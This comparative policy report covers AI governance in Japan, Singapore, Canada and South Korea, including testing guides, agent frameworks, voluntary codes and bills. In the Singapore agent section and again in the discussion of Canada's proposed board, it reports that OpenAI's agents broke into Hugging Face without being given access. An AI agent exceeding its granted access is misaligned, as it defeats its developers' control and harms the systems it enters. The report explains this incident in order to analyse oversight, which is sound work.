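On 14 July 2026, Japan's Cabinet revised its AI policy guidelines, which are separate from the guidelines for business, after only seven months. Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* (2026) links the revision to rapid advances such as the launch of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Ministers called for constantly strengthening defences against cyberattacks and for working with foreign governments and AI developers.

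In this case, a model's capabilities prompted the government to improve defences, but ministers set no threshold at which a developer would have to hold back a model.

The institute had updated its evaluation guide a week earlier, but the new version's tests do not measure how well a model can hack, the ability that worried the Cabinet. Its security tests mostly check whether outsiders can attack the system, and its other tests check whether the system refuses harmful requests. The British template for a cyber safety case does measure hacking ability.

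### Foreign sources and the five-question test

The institute drew the ten original perspectives from Japan's own guidelines, documents by the American standards agency NIST, two Singaporean publications, and the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which the UK published. In Dolowitz and Marsh's terms, this mix of sources is a combination. The institute's summary maps each perspective to its sources. The reference list does not include the UK's 2023 paper or any company's safety framework.

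The red-teaming guide cites an Anthropic article on the challenges of red teaming, a page about OpenAI's network of outside testers, and a NIST draft on managing the misuse of powerful general-purpose models. The institute relied on the companies for guidance on how to attack a model, but left out their policies on what to do with the results, which had already been published.

| Question | Evaluation guide, July 2026 | Red-teaming guide, March 2025 |
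|---|---|---|
| 1. Trigger | None; the advice covers any system based on a language model, with extra items for agents | None; a first exercise before release and more when needed |
| 2. What follows | Repeated evaluation, and a way for people to stop an agent; nothing on withholding a model | A report, an improvement plan and follow-up; nothing on withholding a model |
| 3. Who sets the line and who judges | The business does both, though outside evaluators can help | The business does both, using attackers independent of the system's manager |
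| 4. Safety argument | None, though evaluators check for logs and documents such as model cards | None, though the final report estimates the likelihood and cost of attacks |
| 5. Closeness to a source | Follows Japan's business guidelines and draws on American, Singaporean and British documents | Extends ordinary security testing; cites Anthropic and OpenAI on method only |

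## What does Singapore's testing-centred guidance take from company frameworks?

Singapore, like Japan, writes most of its AI guidance for businesses that build products on other companies' models. It has borrowed advice from the large developers on how to build and test these products, but almost nothing from their frontier safety frameworks. It goes further than Japan by telling each business to set a pass mark for its product before testing it.

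Singapore's guidance comes mainly from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency that regulates the country's digital sector and promotes its growth. IMDA works with the AI Verify Foundation, which Singapore set up to develop testing tools with open-source programmers around the world.

### Room for a threshold in 2024

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI*, written by AI Verify Foundation with IMDA, came out in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit. It covers nine subjects, including accountability, data, incident reporting and security. Most of the advice concerns ordinary products. For example, developers might publish a standard summary, like a food label, of a model's training data, test results and known risks.

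One passage goes beyond this. Developers of advanced models that could affect national security or society would have to tell the government more, and there is "space for policymakers to define the model risk thresholds" above which extra oversight would apply. The UK's 2023 guidance, by contrast, left developers to set the thresholds. The passage does not explain what a threshold would measure or what the oversight would involve, and neither do IMDA's 2026 guides.

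AI Verify Foundation treats dangerous capabilities mainly as a subject for research. It notes a shortage of tests for them and calls for work on early detection of abilities such as self-replication and long-term planning. For testing before release, it recommends benchmarks (standard sets of questions with a way of scoring the answers) and red teaming, but concedes that both "fall far short" of a robust assessment. It suggests that industry and policymakers should agree on a minimum set of safety tests, and that independent testers will eventually need accreditation.

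The framework cites no company's safety framework, although Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs months earlier. Its references to companies concern other matters:

- the promise several of them made at the White House to let outsiders red-team their models
- Microsoft's way of dividing responsibility for security between a cloud provider and its customers
- Anthropic's "Constitutional AI", a training method in which an AI system gives the feedback

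Its authors probably knew about the frameworks. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft all gave feedback, as did Shaun Ee, one of the researchers who compared Anthropic's first policy with the UK's chapter on capability scaling. The list of names doesn't show whether any of them suggested the sentence on thresholds.

### Tools and a trial run

Singapore then put most of its effort into practical testing. On 31 May 2024 it released Project Moonshot, a free toolkit that combines benchmarks with red teaming, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches generative AI testing toolkit Project Moonshot* (2024). A business connects its product to the toolkit, chooses a risk and decides how many prompts to send. In the example in AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*, an OpenAI model judges the answers, and the toolkit turns the score into a grade from A to E. AI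 Verify also has an older testing framework, a checklist of good practice based on 11 principles.

In February 2025 IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation launched a trial that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot* (2025) draws two lessons from the trial. The first is that the tolerable amount of error depends on the use, so a clinic can accept less than a shop's help desk. The second is that a product connecting a model to a company's data and software can fail in more places than the model alone. Most testing, however, still concentrated on models.

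IMDA used the results to draft a guide to testing whole products and opened it for comment on 28 May 2025, as Frontier Enterprise's *Singapore opens for scrutiny its ‘starter kit’ for generative AI apps* reported. AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* lists the draft's four risks as hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to hostile prompts. The final version, IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (January 2026), adds biased decisions to the list.

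### A pass mark for a refund chatbot

Suppose a shop has built a chatbot to answer questions about refunds. It decides that the main risk is inaccuracy, because wrong answers will cost it money and annoy customers. The starter kit suggests at least 30–50 test questions for a narrow topic like this. The shop writes the questions, takes the correct answers from its own policy, and asks the chatbot each question.

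To mark a long answer, the shop splits it into separate claims. The kit's example, an answer about returning headphones, contains five claims. The verdicts below assume an invented refund policy.

| The chatbot's claim | Correct? |
|---|---|
| The customer can get a refund | Yes |
| The customer must return the headphones within 14 days | No, the policy allows 30 |
| The customer pays for the return | Yes |
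| The shop will refund the full price | Yes |
| The refund takes 5–7 business days | Yes |

Precision is the share of the chatbot's claims that are correct, here 4 out of 5, or 80%. Completeness is the share of the full correct answer that the chatbot gave. If the policy also requires the original packaging, the full answer has six claims and the chatbot gave four of them, or 67%. IMDA suggests that a business may care more about precision, since customers can ask follow-up questions. The shop might disagree here, because a customer who has thrown away the box won't know to ask.

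The shop should set its pass mark before it sees any results, so that nobody can adjust the mark to fit them. IMDA gives no figure, because a medical tool needs to be more accurate than a general help desk. It suggests comparing the product with people doing the same job, similar products, the underlying model or the previous version. If the shop's own staff average 90% precision on the same questions, it could require the chatbot to match them. A chatbot that scored 86% would then need more work and another test. The shop could lower the mark afterwards only for a good reason, such as a new safeguard that catches errors before customers see them.

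Comparing a product with its previous version has the same weakness as Cohere's launch rule, since a new version can be no worse than the old one and still be unsafe.

Some of IMDA's pass marks allow no failures on the benchmark. They apply to illegal content, such as material that supports terrorism, and to high-stakes subjects such as self-harm. A business whose product falls short should fix it and test again until it passes. IMDA calls these marks "hard-gates", and they are the closest thing in Singapore's guidance to an if-then commitment. IMDA also classes help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as undesirable content, but its test for this, like Japan's tests, covers only what the product outputs, not the knowledge the model contains.

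A perfect score does not rule out rare failures, as Japan's red-teaming guide also warns. IMDA acknowledges this, but it underestimates how hard such failures are to find. It estimates that detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts, but that many would have only a 63% chance of revealing a failure (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). Reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000. The error would matter a great deal for a product that might help someone make a weapon, though it hardly matters for refunds.

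The Singapore government's chatbots can use Litmus, a testing service from its technology agency, GovTech. Litmus has 1,600 prompts and by default requires 95% safe responses, so a chatbot that answered all of them could give 80 unsafe answers and still pass. However, even one failure on a hard-gate subject calls for investigation.

### Limiting what an agent can reach

Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, launched separate guidance on AI agents at the World Economic Forum on 22 January 2026 (MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026)). Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) calls it the first governance framework designed specifically for agents. IMDA revised it in May after more than 60 companies commented. The current edition, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026),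 is for organisations that use agents, whether they build or buy them, and groups its advice into four "dimensions".

The first is to assess the risks and "bound" them before the agent starts work. An organisation considers how much damage a mistake could do, which depends on factors such as whether the agent can see sensitive data, change records or take irreversible actions. It also considers how likely a mistake is, which rises with the agent's independence and the complexity of the task. It then gives the agent only the tools and data it needs, makes it follow a set procedure where possible, and prepares a way to take it offline. IMDA prefers limits built into the software to instructions in a prompt, since removing a tool is safer than telling the agent not to use it.

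One case study covers Dayos, a software company that uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how serious a mistake would be, whether staff could reverse it and whether a person could realistically check each step.

| Share of requests | Example | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets | Handle the request alone, with an audit of a sample every two weeks |
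| 30% | Diagnosing a failed connection between systems | Propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
| 10% | Security changes | Nothing |

These limits depend on the task, not the model's abilities. If Dayos switched to a far more capable model, password resets would still be low-risk and security changes still off limits. IMDA does advise organisations to review an agent when its model changes, but that review covers how the agent will behave in its job, whereas a company with a capability threshold would ask what the new model could do for someone who meant harm.

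IMDA uses "capabilities" differently from the companies' frameworks, as another name for an agent's "action-space", the actions that its tools and permissions allow. On that definition, an agent whose only tool is a search of the staff handbook has very limited capabilities, even if its underlying model could guide a novice through making a pathogen.

Limits on access also work only if the agent cannot get around them. In July 2026, two months after the revised guidance came out, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without having been given access. A highly capable agent may therefore need stronger limits than a weak one doing the same job. IMDA recommends attempting forbidden actions to check that the restrictions hold, but it doesn't suggest measuring how well the underlying model can hack. Company frameworks cover this with their cyber thresholds.

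The second dimension is human accountability. Organisations should decide who is responsible for what, and require a person's approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. IMDA warns that people come to trust a system that usually works. It suggests tracking how often reviewers reject an agent's proposals and how quickly they respond, because reviewers who approve all proposals within seconds are probably not reading them.

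The third dimension covers technical controls, including tests before deployment. Testers check whether the agent completes its task, follows company policy, uses the right tools and handles errors. They should run each test several times. In one trial, Google and three Singapore government agencies tested an agent that helped people apply for social assistance and found that it often included personal details the application did not need. After testing, organisations should introduce an agent gradually and monitor it.

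The fourth dimension concerns users, who should know what an agent can do and whom to contact when it goes wrong. Employees also need enough practice to do the work themselves if the agent fails.

When all this is in place, each organisation decides whether the remaining risk is tolerable. IMDA sets no limit of its own and has no rule about withholding a model. For engineering advice, it cites Anthropic's guides to building and evaluating agents, OpenAI's practical guide, Google's approach to agent security and Meta's "Rule of Two" for limiting agents' access. None of these is a frontier safety framework, and IMDA left out the companies' promises about when to stop.

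### Testing with other institutes

Singapore's AI safety institute does test the models themselves. It grew out of the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre that Singapore founded in 2022 with S$50 million. The institute has been one of the more active members of the international network of institutes.

In the network's first joint exercise, in November 2024, experts from Singapore, the United States and the UK tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, hallucination and performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method could change the results, which is a problem for applying one threshold across countries.

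Singapore led the next exercise, in which institutes tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round safeguards. The safeguards varied in strength between languages and types of harm. Automated judges also varied in reliability compared with human reviewers, which matters for tools like Moonshot that use one model to mark another.

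A third exercise in 2025 tested agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led on cyberattacks. The participants focused on how to run such tests, so they did not rank models. The division of work matched the two countries' guidance, with Singapore working on harms that businesses face every day and the UK on a dangerous capability.

### The Singapore Consensus

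Researchers meeting in Singapore have discussed frontier concepts more fully than the government's guidance does. In April 2025 the government hosted a conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries, including scientists from the United States and China and staff of leading AI companies. The conference produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in May.

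The Singapore Consensus divides research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after deployment. The work on assessment includes tests for dangerous capabilities and for the risk of losing control of AI, which the 2024 framework had also placed under research. The Consensus is an agenda for scientists and puts no duty on developers, so Singapore could promote the study of dangerous capabilities without deciding what a company should do if it found one.

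### Should guidance start with the deployer?

The best argument for Singapore's approach is that many failures happen in products. Testing a model for biological weapons risks would not have caught the refund chatbot's wrong deadline. The shop knows its own policy and can correct the chatbot, while the model's developer may never hear of the mistake. No Singaporean company had signed the Seoul commitments either, so guidance for businesses that use AI reaches far more local companies than guidance for frontier developers would.

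But those businesses depend on tests they did not run. IMDA advises them to use the developer's safety results when judging how likely a problem is, and warns that outside suppliers can be hard to observe and control. If a developer missed a dangerous ability, a shop testing refund questions would not find it. The shop also cannot do anything about a criminal who uses the same model through another service or has stolen the weights.

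Singapore's 2024 framework allowed for both asking deployers to test their products and setting a threshold for the underlying models, but the government has so far developed only the guidance on testing. That guidance is well suited to the companies it addresses, though it relies on developers or other governments to deal with the most dangerous models.

### The five-question test

| Question | Generative AI framework, 2024 | Starter kit, January 2026 | Agentic AI framework, May 2026 |
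|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Trigger | None yet, though policymakers could set risk thresholds for models | None; the extent of testing depends on the product's use | None; the controls depend on the agent's access, independence and task |
| 2. What follows | Testing, disclosure and incident reporting | Repairs and new tests until the product passes | Limits, human approval, tests and monitoring; nothing on withholding a model |
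| 3. Who sets the line and who judges | Policymakers would set it; no judge named | The business does both, unless a regulation fixes the figure | The organisation does both |
| 4. Safety argument | None | None, though test results support a claim that the product meets its pass mark | None, though the organisation evaluates the remaining risk |
| 5. Closeness to a source | Builds on Singapore's 2020 framework; cites no company framework | Aligned with American and international standards; uses industry tests | Builds on the 2020 framework; cites companies' engineering guides |

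All three documents are voluntary, but Bird & Bird's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* points out that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A company whose agent wrongly deleted customers' records could not defend itself by saying the guidance was optional.

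## What did Canada keep after its AI bill lapsed?

Canada kept the voluntary code that its government wrote in 2023 to cover the wait for the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). The government had introduced that bill in June 2022, two and a half years before South Korea passed its own AI bill. AIDA lapsed in January 2025, and the November 2026 budget proposed no successor, according to Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026). Since 2023, Canada has added a guide to the code, a safety institute, a national strategy, and two bills on online safety and privacy that are not yet law. As of early December 2026, none of these sets a capability threshold or requires a developer to publish a safety framework.

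### Eighteen measures

The industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, announced the code on 27 September 2023, according to *ISED’s Voluntary Code of Conduct on the Responsible Development and Management* (Hodgett, Ip and Safnuk, 2023). ISED is his department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. The code is for firms that develop or manage generative AI systems with general-purpose capabilities, such as ChatGPT, including firms that do both. Developers build and test a system, and managers put it into operation, control access to it and monitor it.

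Firms that sign ISED's *Voluntary Code of Conduct on the Responsible Development and Management* (2023) commit to working towards six outcomes through 18 measures. Measures marked with an asterisk apply only when a system is available for public use.

| Outcome | Developers | Managers |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Set up risk management; share information with other firms; use several lines of defence, including outside audits before release* | Set up risk management; share information with other firms |
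| Safety | Assess foreseeable harms, including malicious use; add safeguards; advise firms that build on the system | Assess foreseeable harms, including malicious use |
| Fairness and equity | Check training data; test for biased output | None |
| Transparency | Publish the system's capabilities and limits*; offer a free way to detect its output*; describe its training data* | Label systems that people could mistake for humans |
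| Human oversight and monitoring | Keep a database of incidents | Watch for harmful use, then tell the developer or restrict use |
| Validity and robustness | Test widely; red-team; benchmark; guard against cyberattack | Guard against cyberattack* |

The extra measures for public systems reflect the sensible idea that more people can misuse a system if more people can reach it. A company's internal assistant and a public chatbot might run on the same model, but only the chatbot's developer would need outside auditors.

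Fourteen organisations had signed the voluntary code by early November 2023, including Cohere, BlackBerry and OpenText. Some were not companies that build AI, such as the Council of Canadian Innovators, a business lobby group, and the research institutes Mila and Amii, so the total overstates how many companies had changed the way they build AI. The number of signatories had reached 46 by 6 March 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada moves toward safe and responsible artificial intelligence* (2025). The six newest were mostly users or suppliers of technology, such as the bank CIBC and the chipmaker Intel. Cohere, which later wrote a framework without capability thresholds, was the only early signatory among the twelve frontier developers that METR compared.

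### Performance tests and dangerous abilities

Only one developer, Anthropic, published a frontier framework that September, eight days before the code, and it probably had little influence on the Canadian text. Officials consulted the public from early August to mid-September and heard from 92 respondents, according to the OECD's *Voluntary Code of Conduct on the Responsible Development and Management* (2026). Several of the code's measures are closer to the promises leading companies made at the White House in July, which also covered red teaming, watermarks and public reports on what models can do. But these are fairly obvious precautions, and Canadian officials could have thought of them on their own.

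Suppose a signatory has built a public chatbot on a model that could guide a novice through culturing a dangerous pathogen. Under the code, the signatory should assess the foreseeable harms and adopt proportionate safeguards. If it thinks of biological weapons, it will presumably train the model to refuse such requests and have testers try to get around the refusals. But ISED doesn't mention weapons, and its main example of misuse is deception with faked images, video and voices.

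The other tests would probably not reveal the problem either. ISED asks developers to test a system across many tasks to "measure performance and ensure robustness", and to benchmark it against recognised standards. A chatbot could do well on these tests without being asked about pathogens. Anthropic, by contrast, had promised to look for dangerous abilities whether or not anyone wanted the model to have them.

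The safety outcome comes closest to an if-then commitment, because the mitigations needed for safe operation should be in place before deployment. Taken strictly, this means a developer without adequate safeguards should not release its system. But signatories promise only to work towards the outcomes, and ISED sets no standard for deciding which mitigations a system needs. The code does not cover pausing development or mention the theft of model weights, although a thorough assessment of cyber risk would include theft.

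Canada asked for more outside checks than Anthropic had promised. The code recommends third-party audits before the release of any public system, while Anthropic had included audits in its sketch of level 4, which none of its models had reached. ISED didn't specify what the auditors should examine or what should happen if they found a serious fault.

### The Act and its amendments

ISED presented the code as a set of measures to adopt "in advance of binding regulation" under AIDA, part of Bill C-27. The Logic's *Cohere, Ada, OpenText sign on to Ottawa’s voluntary code for generative AI* explains that AIDA would have put duties on people who develop or deploy "high-impact systems". ISED would have defined those systems later in regulations, so MPs would have voted on the law without knowing which systems it covered. The House of Commons industry committee began its review on 26 September 2023,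 the day before Champagne announced the code.

Champagne answered this criticism in letters to the committee that October and November. He proposed seven classes of high-impact system, covering those used for:

- decisions about hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal
- decisions about whether to offer someone a service, and at what price
- biometric identification, or inferring a person's behaviour or state of mind
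- moderating and ranking content online
- health care and emergency services
- decisions by courts and tribunals
- police work

These classes depend on what people do with a system, so a model's abilities would not have affected its class. Champagne also proposed separate duties for general-purpose systems, which are designed to be used in, or adapted to, many fields and purposes. Before first making such a system available, a developer would have had to assess the harm that foreseeable uses might cause, reduce the risks, test whether its precautions worked and describe the system in plain language. The developer would also have had to help the public recognise the system's output as AI-generated.

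The proposed duties on general-purpose systems closely resembled the code but would have been legally binding. They depended on a system's versatility, so they would have applied to a modest writing assistant as well as to the most capable model. Champagne proposed no compute threshold or list of dangerous abilities.

As introduced, the bill would have let the minister order a company to stop using or withdraw a high-impact system if there were reasonable grounds to believe that it created a serious risk of imminent harm. No company framework could give a public official that power. But the minister might have struggled to use it against a model that could help a terrorist before any terrorist had tried to use the model. Capability thresholds are meant for that situation because they require action before anyone misuses the capability.

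### Objections and prorogation

Civil society groups and many academics thought the bill was too weak and badly drafted. ISED had not consulted the public before introducing it, and would have both promoted and policed the AI industry. The bill did not cover the government's own use of AI, and it defined harm mainly as harm to individuals, so it would have been hard to apply to damage to a community or an election. Businesses complained that its terms were vague, that its duties might not match those in other countries and that some breaches would be crimes. Others, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, urged Parliament to pass the bill soon and improve it later.

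The amendments did not satisfy the critics, and putting so much of the Act's content into late amendments gave the committee more to examine. Bill C-27 had passed its second reading in April 2023, according to MLT Aikins' *The legal landscape of generative AI in Canada*, but it was still in committee when Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025. Unfinished government bills lapse at prorogation. The House can agree to revive them in the next session, but an election came first, so a new government would have had to introduce a new bill. Global Relay's *AIDA* attributes the bill's failure to the heavy criticism and the suspension of Parliament. The criticism probably mattered more, because the bill had already been before Parliament for two and a half years when the session ended.

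### Advice for firms that run AI systems

Two months after the bill lapsed, the government published ISED's *Implementation guide for managers of Artificial intelligence systems*. It expands the six measures that apply to managers and leaves out the twelve that apply only to developers. ISED stresses that the guide is "not a checklist" and acknowledges that managers cannot deal with every problem in the underlying model.

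Much of the guide's advice covers steps managers might take before buying a system, such as asking suppliers for documents on development, testing methods and known limitations, and including bias tests in their criteria for choosing a supplier. Once the system is in use, they might rate each risk by its likelihood and severity, run adversarial tests and give people several ways to report problems. An earlier guide for operators of critical infrastructure also covers the risks of deploying AI. CFDIR, a forum on the resilience of digital infrastructure, published it as *Operationalizing The GenAI Voluntary Code Of Conduct For Canadian Critical Infrastructure Entities* (2024).

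ISED also suggests a policy on when to switch a system off. One of its examples of an AI system is a tool that sorts job applicants' résumés. An employer might decide in advance to stop using the tool if it rejected qualified women more often than equally qualified men. That would be an if-then rule, but the employer would choose the trigger and base it on the tool's record at one task.

The guide's reading list includes a draft of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The final version calls for developers to define risk tiers by capability. ISED noted that the code was mostly for developers but also relevant to managers of high-impact systems. Canadian officials thus referred businesses to an official text that covered the most capable models, but did not write a Canadian equivalent.

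### The institute and its money

The government promised C$50 million in April 2024 for a Canadian AI Safety Institute to assess the harm that "advanced or nefarious" systems might do, The Logic reported. It launched the institute that November. The institute funds projects that academics propose through CIFAR, a research organisation that coordinates Canada's network of AI institutes, and work by the National Research Council on the government's own priorities. A group led by Bengio advises the institute on what to study.

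In June 2026 the government promised the institute another C$50 million to track emerging risks, extend its technical research and carry out "transparent evaluations" of AI models. On 3 December Evan Solomon, the AI minister, added C$2 million for research on cyber defence, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). Days earlier, the government had disclosed an AI-enabled attack on federal systems that affected at least 4,600 people and organisations and about 125,000 documents in an online export-control system.

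The new money could make the institute's testing more useful, but no Canadian law requires a developer to give it a model. Like its British and South Korean counterparts, the institute cannot block a release. The government has also not said what test score would be worrying.

### The strategy of June 2026

Prime Minister Mark Carney launched the national strategy, AI for All, on 4 June 2026. ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* treats safety largely as a condition for getting more people to use AI. About 12% of Canadian businesses used AI, and the government wants 60% to use it by 2034. In one international survey, Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI systems, and half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity. Officials concluded that people will not adopt a technology they consider dangerous, so protecting them will speed up adoption.

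The government therefore plans a certification programme to help people identify trustworthy AI products, along with work on watermarks and technical standards. It hasn't yet explained what a product must do to be certified. Certification could reassure a clinic choosing software, but it would have little bearing on a dangerous model that its developer had not yet put on the market.

Canada's strategy says the country will "proactively work with frontier AI companies" and other countries to protect critical systems from cyber and national security threats. In February 2026, Canada also formed an alliance with Germany to develop shared evaluation standards and benchmarks. The two governments could use these to set a capability threshold, a score above which a model needs stronger safeguards, but so far they have announced only that they intend to cooperate on measurement.

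The government is also investing in AI companies and researchers. The budget highlighted an equity investment of up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere and C$150 million for LawZero, Bengio's non-profit. Germany is adding €100 million to LawZero, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design and could oversee less trustworthy systems. The investments may improve how some models behave, but they would not stop a developer that ignored the results.

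### Chatbots, children and personal data

Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which the government introduced on 10 June 2026, would put binding duties on some AI companies. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) describes a temporary ban on social media accounts for people under 16 as the bill's centrepiece. The bill would also prohibit chatbots from posing as humans. The 2023 code had already called on managers to prevent this by labelling chatbots.

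The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* lists three duties for chatbot services. They would have to reduce the risk of a chatbot communicating harmful content, reduce the risk of it behaving harmfully, and take emergency measures in a crisis. Every regulated service would also have to publish a Digital Safety Plan, a report on how it had met its obligations.

A Digital Safety Plan would be the closest thing in Canada to a compulsory safety framework, since a company would have to explain its precautions in public. But a frontier framework sets out what a developer will do if a future model becomes dangerous, while the plan would report on a service people already use. A model that a company was still training, or used only for its own research, would apparently need no plan. Even if "harmful content" included instructions for making a weapon, the first duty, like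 Japan's tests, would cover the chatbot's answers to users rather than the knowledge contained in the model.

The government also introduced Bill C-36 in June. It would strengthen privacy rights, especially for children, and require companies to be more open about how automated systems use personal information. Because the bill covers how data is handled, it is an unlikely place for rules on dangerous capabilities. For example, a model trained only on public chemistry papers might raise few privacy concerns and still be dangerous.

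A new regulator would enforce both bills. The budget proposes C$176.3 million over five years to set it up, more than three times the C$50 million promised to the AI Safety Institute in the June strategy. BetaKit reported that the regulator could issue binding orders and fines of up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue. Solomon promised "billions of dollars in fines", but a 3% fine would reach C$1 billion only if a company's global revenue exceeded about C$33 billion, as it does for a few of the largest developers.

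Neither bill was law by the time of the budget. The Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026) listed no second-reading debate on C-34 as of late July, and Gowling WLG still described both bills as proposals on 10 November.

### A board like the one for banks

In September 2026, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower AI development, Carney suggested a "technology stability board". CityNews' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026) reports that he wanted to model it on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations. Carney chaired that board from 2011 to 2018.

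The Financial Stability Board publishes an annual list of banks whose failure would endanger the whole financial system. It cannot compel banks to do anything, but national supervisors make the listed banks hold extra capital. An AI board could work the same way, naming the models that need stronger safeguards and leaving member countries to require those safeguards. The list would amount to an international threshold. To enforce it, Canada would need a supervisor with authority over models, but the regulator proposed in the two bills would oversee online services and privacy.

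Solomon described a more active body on 22 September. Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* reports him saying that the board would evaluate models before release to make sure they were "aligned" with what they were supposed to do. That would catch a model that disobeys its developers, as OpenAI's agents had when they broke into Hugging Face, but it might miss a model that helps a terrorist when asked, which is the danger behind most thresholds for biological weapons.

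Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, told a conference that a few Silicon Valley firms should not set the standard and then make it harder for others to follow. He wanted rules based on today's technology and what people can foresee in the near future, the same preference that had led Cohere to reject thresholds. His concern about who writes the rules is fair, though an international board would partly address it by giving the job to governments.

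By December the board was still an idea. In the budget, the government said only that it would explore a new body to develop shared safety standards, assess advanced models and coordinate responses to new risks. On 3 December Solomon said that something had to be set up "very quickly", but did not confirm that this would happen.

Canada joined a France-led declaration on 9 November, alongside governments including Japan's and companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere. According to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, the signatories agreed to work on a common approach to risk management and on early warnings of serious cyber incidents or losses of control. They also plan a public repository of risk assessments in a standard format, which would help outsiders compare models. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology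 law centre at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the text but predicted that it would never work without regulators to follow up. The declaration is not binding, so a company could sign it and contribute little to the repository.

### The five-question test

The strategy and the proposed board do not yet place any duties on developers, so the comparison covers only the code, the lapsed Act and the chatbot rules.

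| Question | Voluntary code, 2023 | AIDA with the 2023 amendments | Bill C-34, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Trigger | None based on dangerous ability; the code covers general-purpose generative systems, with more measures for public ones | Use in one of seven classes, with separate duties for any general-purpose system | Running a regulated social media or chatbot service |
| 2. What follows | Risk assessment, safeguards and testing; no clear rule on withholding a system | Similar duties in law, and a power to halt a high-impact system that threatened imminent harm | Measures against harmful content and behaviour, and a published plan |
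| 3. Who sets the line and who judges | The firm does both, with outside audits for public systems | The government would have set the classes; firms would have assessed their systems under official supervision | Parliament would set the duties and a new regulator would enforce them |
| 4. Safety argument | None | None, though firms would have had to assess risks and test their precautions | None, though firms would explain how they met their duties |
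| 5. Closeness to a source | Overlaps with the companies' White House promises; no sign of a frontier framework | Nearer to the EU's use-based tiers than to any company's framework | Follows an earlier Canadian bill on online harms |

The online harms bill in the last column dates from February 2024 and lapsed in the same prorogation as AIDA. It included Digital Safety Plans and a duty for online services to act responsibly. Carney's government brought those ideas back and extended them to chatbots, but it has not revived AIDA's duties for general-purpose systems.

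## Do duties follow from what a model can do or from how it is used?

Canada's lapsed Act would have attached duties to seven classes of use, whatever the model's abilities. South Korea has a similar list in force. Its AI Basic Act sets duties for "high-impact" uses of AI, separate from the frontier duty for models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP. The list affects many more companies than the frontier duty does, because hospitals, banks and employers all use AI in the fields it covers.

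### South Korea's high-impact uses

A system is high-impact if it could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights and somebody uses it in a listed field. According to Baker Botts, the ministry's draft guideline of September 2025 covered these fields:

- energy, drinking water and nuclear power
- health care and medical devices
- biometric analysis in criminal investigations and arrests
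- recruitment and loan screening
- transport
- public services
- primary and secondary education

The company first decides for itself whether its system qualifies, using the ministry's criteria and examples for each field. In recruitment, for example, a tool that ranks applicants affects who gets a job, while one that books interview rooms hardly affects anyone's rights and so probably falls outside the category. A firm that is unsure may send the ministry a form asking for confirmation. Officials can consult an expert committee before they answer, and the courts would settle any dispute, but no step in this procedure involves measuring the model's general abilities.

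The drafts also set out the firm's duties for its ranking tool. It would write a risk management policy, make particular people responsible for it, and have technical, legal and ethics staff review the system. It would prepare a plan for explaining the tool's output, the main criteria behind the result and what is known about the training data, as far as technically feasible. An applicant might learn that the score depended mostly on years of experience. The firm would also test unusual cases, monitor the tool in use and compensate people it harmed. A person would need to be able to interrupt the tool or roll it back. The firm would keep its records for five years.

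The company would then publish the main points on its website, leaving out trade secrets, along with the name and contact details of the manager responsible. Developers covered by the frontier duty do not have to publish their results, so the public can learn more about how a company manages a recruitment tool than about how a developer manages one of the world's largest models.

An employer that buys the tool has less to do. If the developer has already carried out a measure and the employer does not substantially change what the system does, the ministry may treat the employer as having carried it out too. This spares small firms from duplicating work, but it overlooks harm that comes from how a customer uses a product. For example, an employer could automatically reject everyone in the lower half of the ranking without changing the software.

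Min argues in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* that this relief is one of the ways the government narrowed the law. The ministry could also have added fields to the list by decree but chose not to. Min expects meaningful oversight to come from the Personal Information Protection Act, which has a strong enforcement agency. That is reasonable for hiring and lending, where decisions use personal data, but much less so for a water plant or a model that can explain how to make a pathogen.

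### How closely the lists follow the EU's

The EU AI Act names eight areas of high-risk use. It also covers AI in products that already need outside safety checks, such as many medical devices. The table compares the EU's list with South Korea's and with the classes that Canada's industry minister proposed in 2023.

| Use | EU | South Korea | Canada (lapsed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Yes | Yes | Yes |
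| Loans and access to services | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Health care | Mainly medical devices and emergency triage | Yes | Yes |
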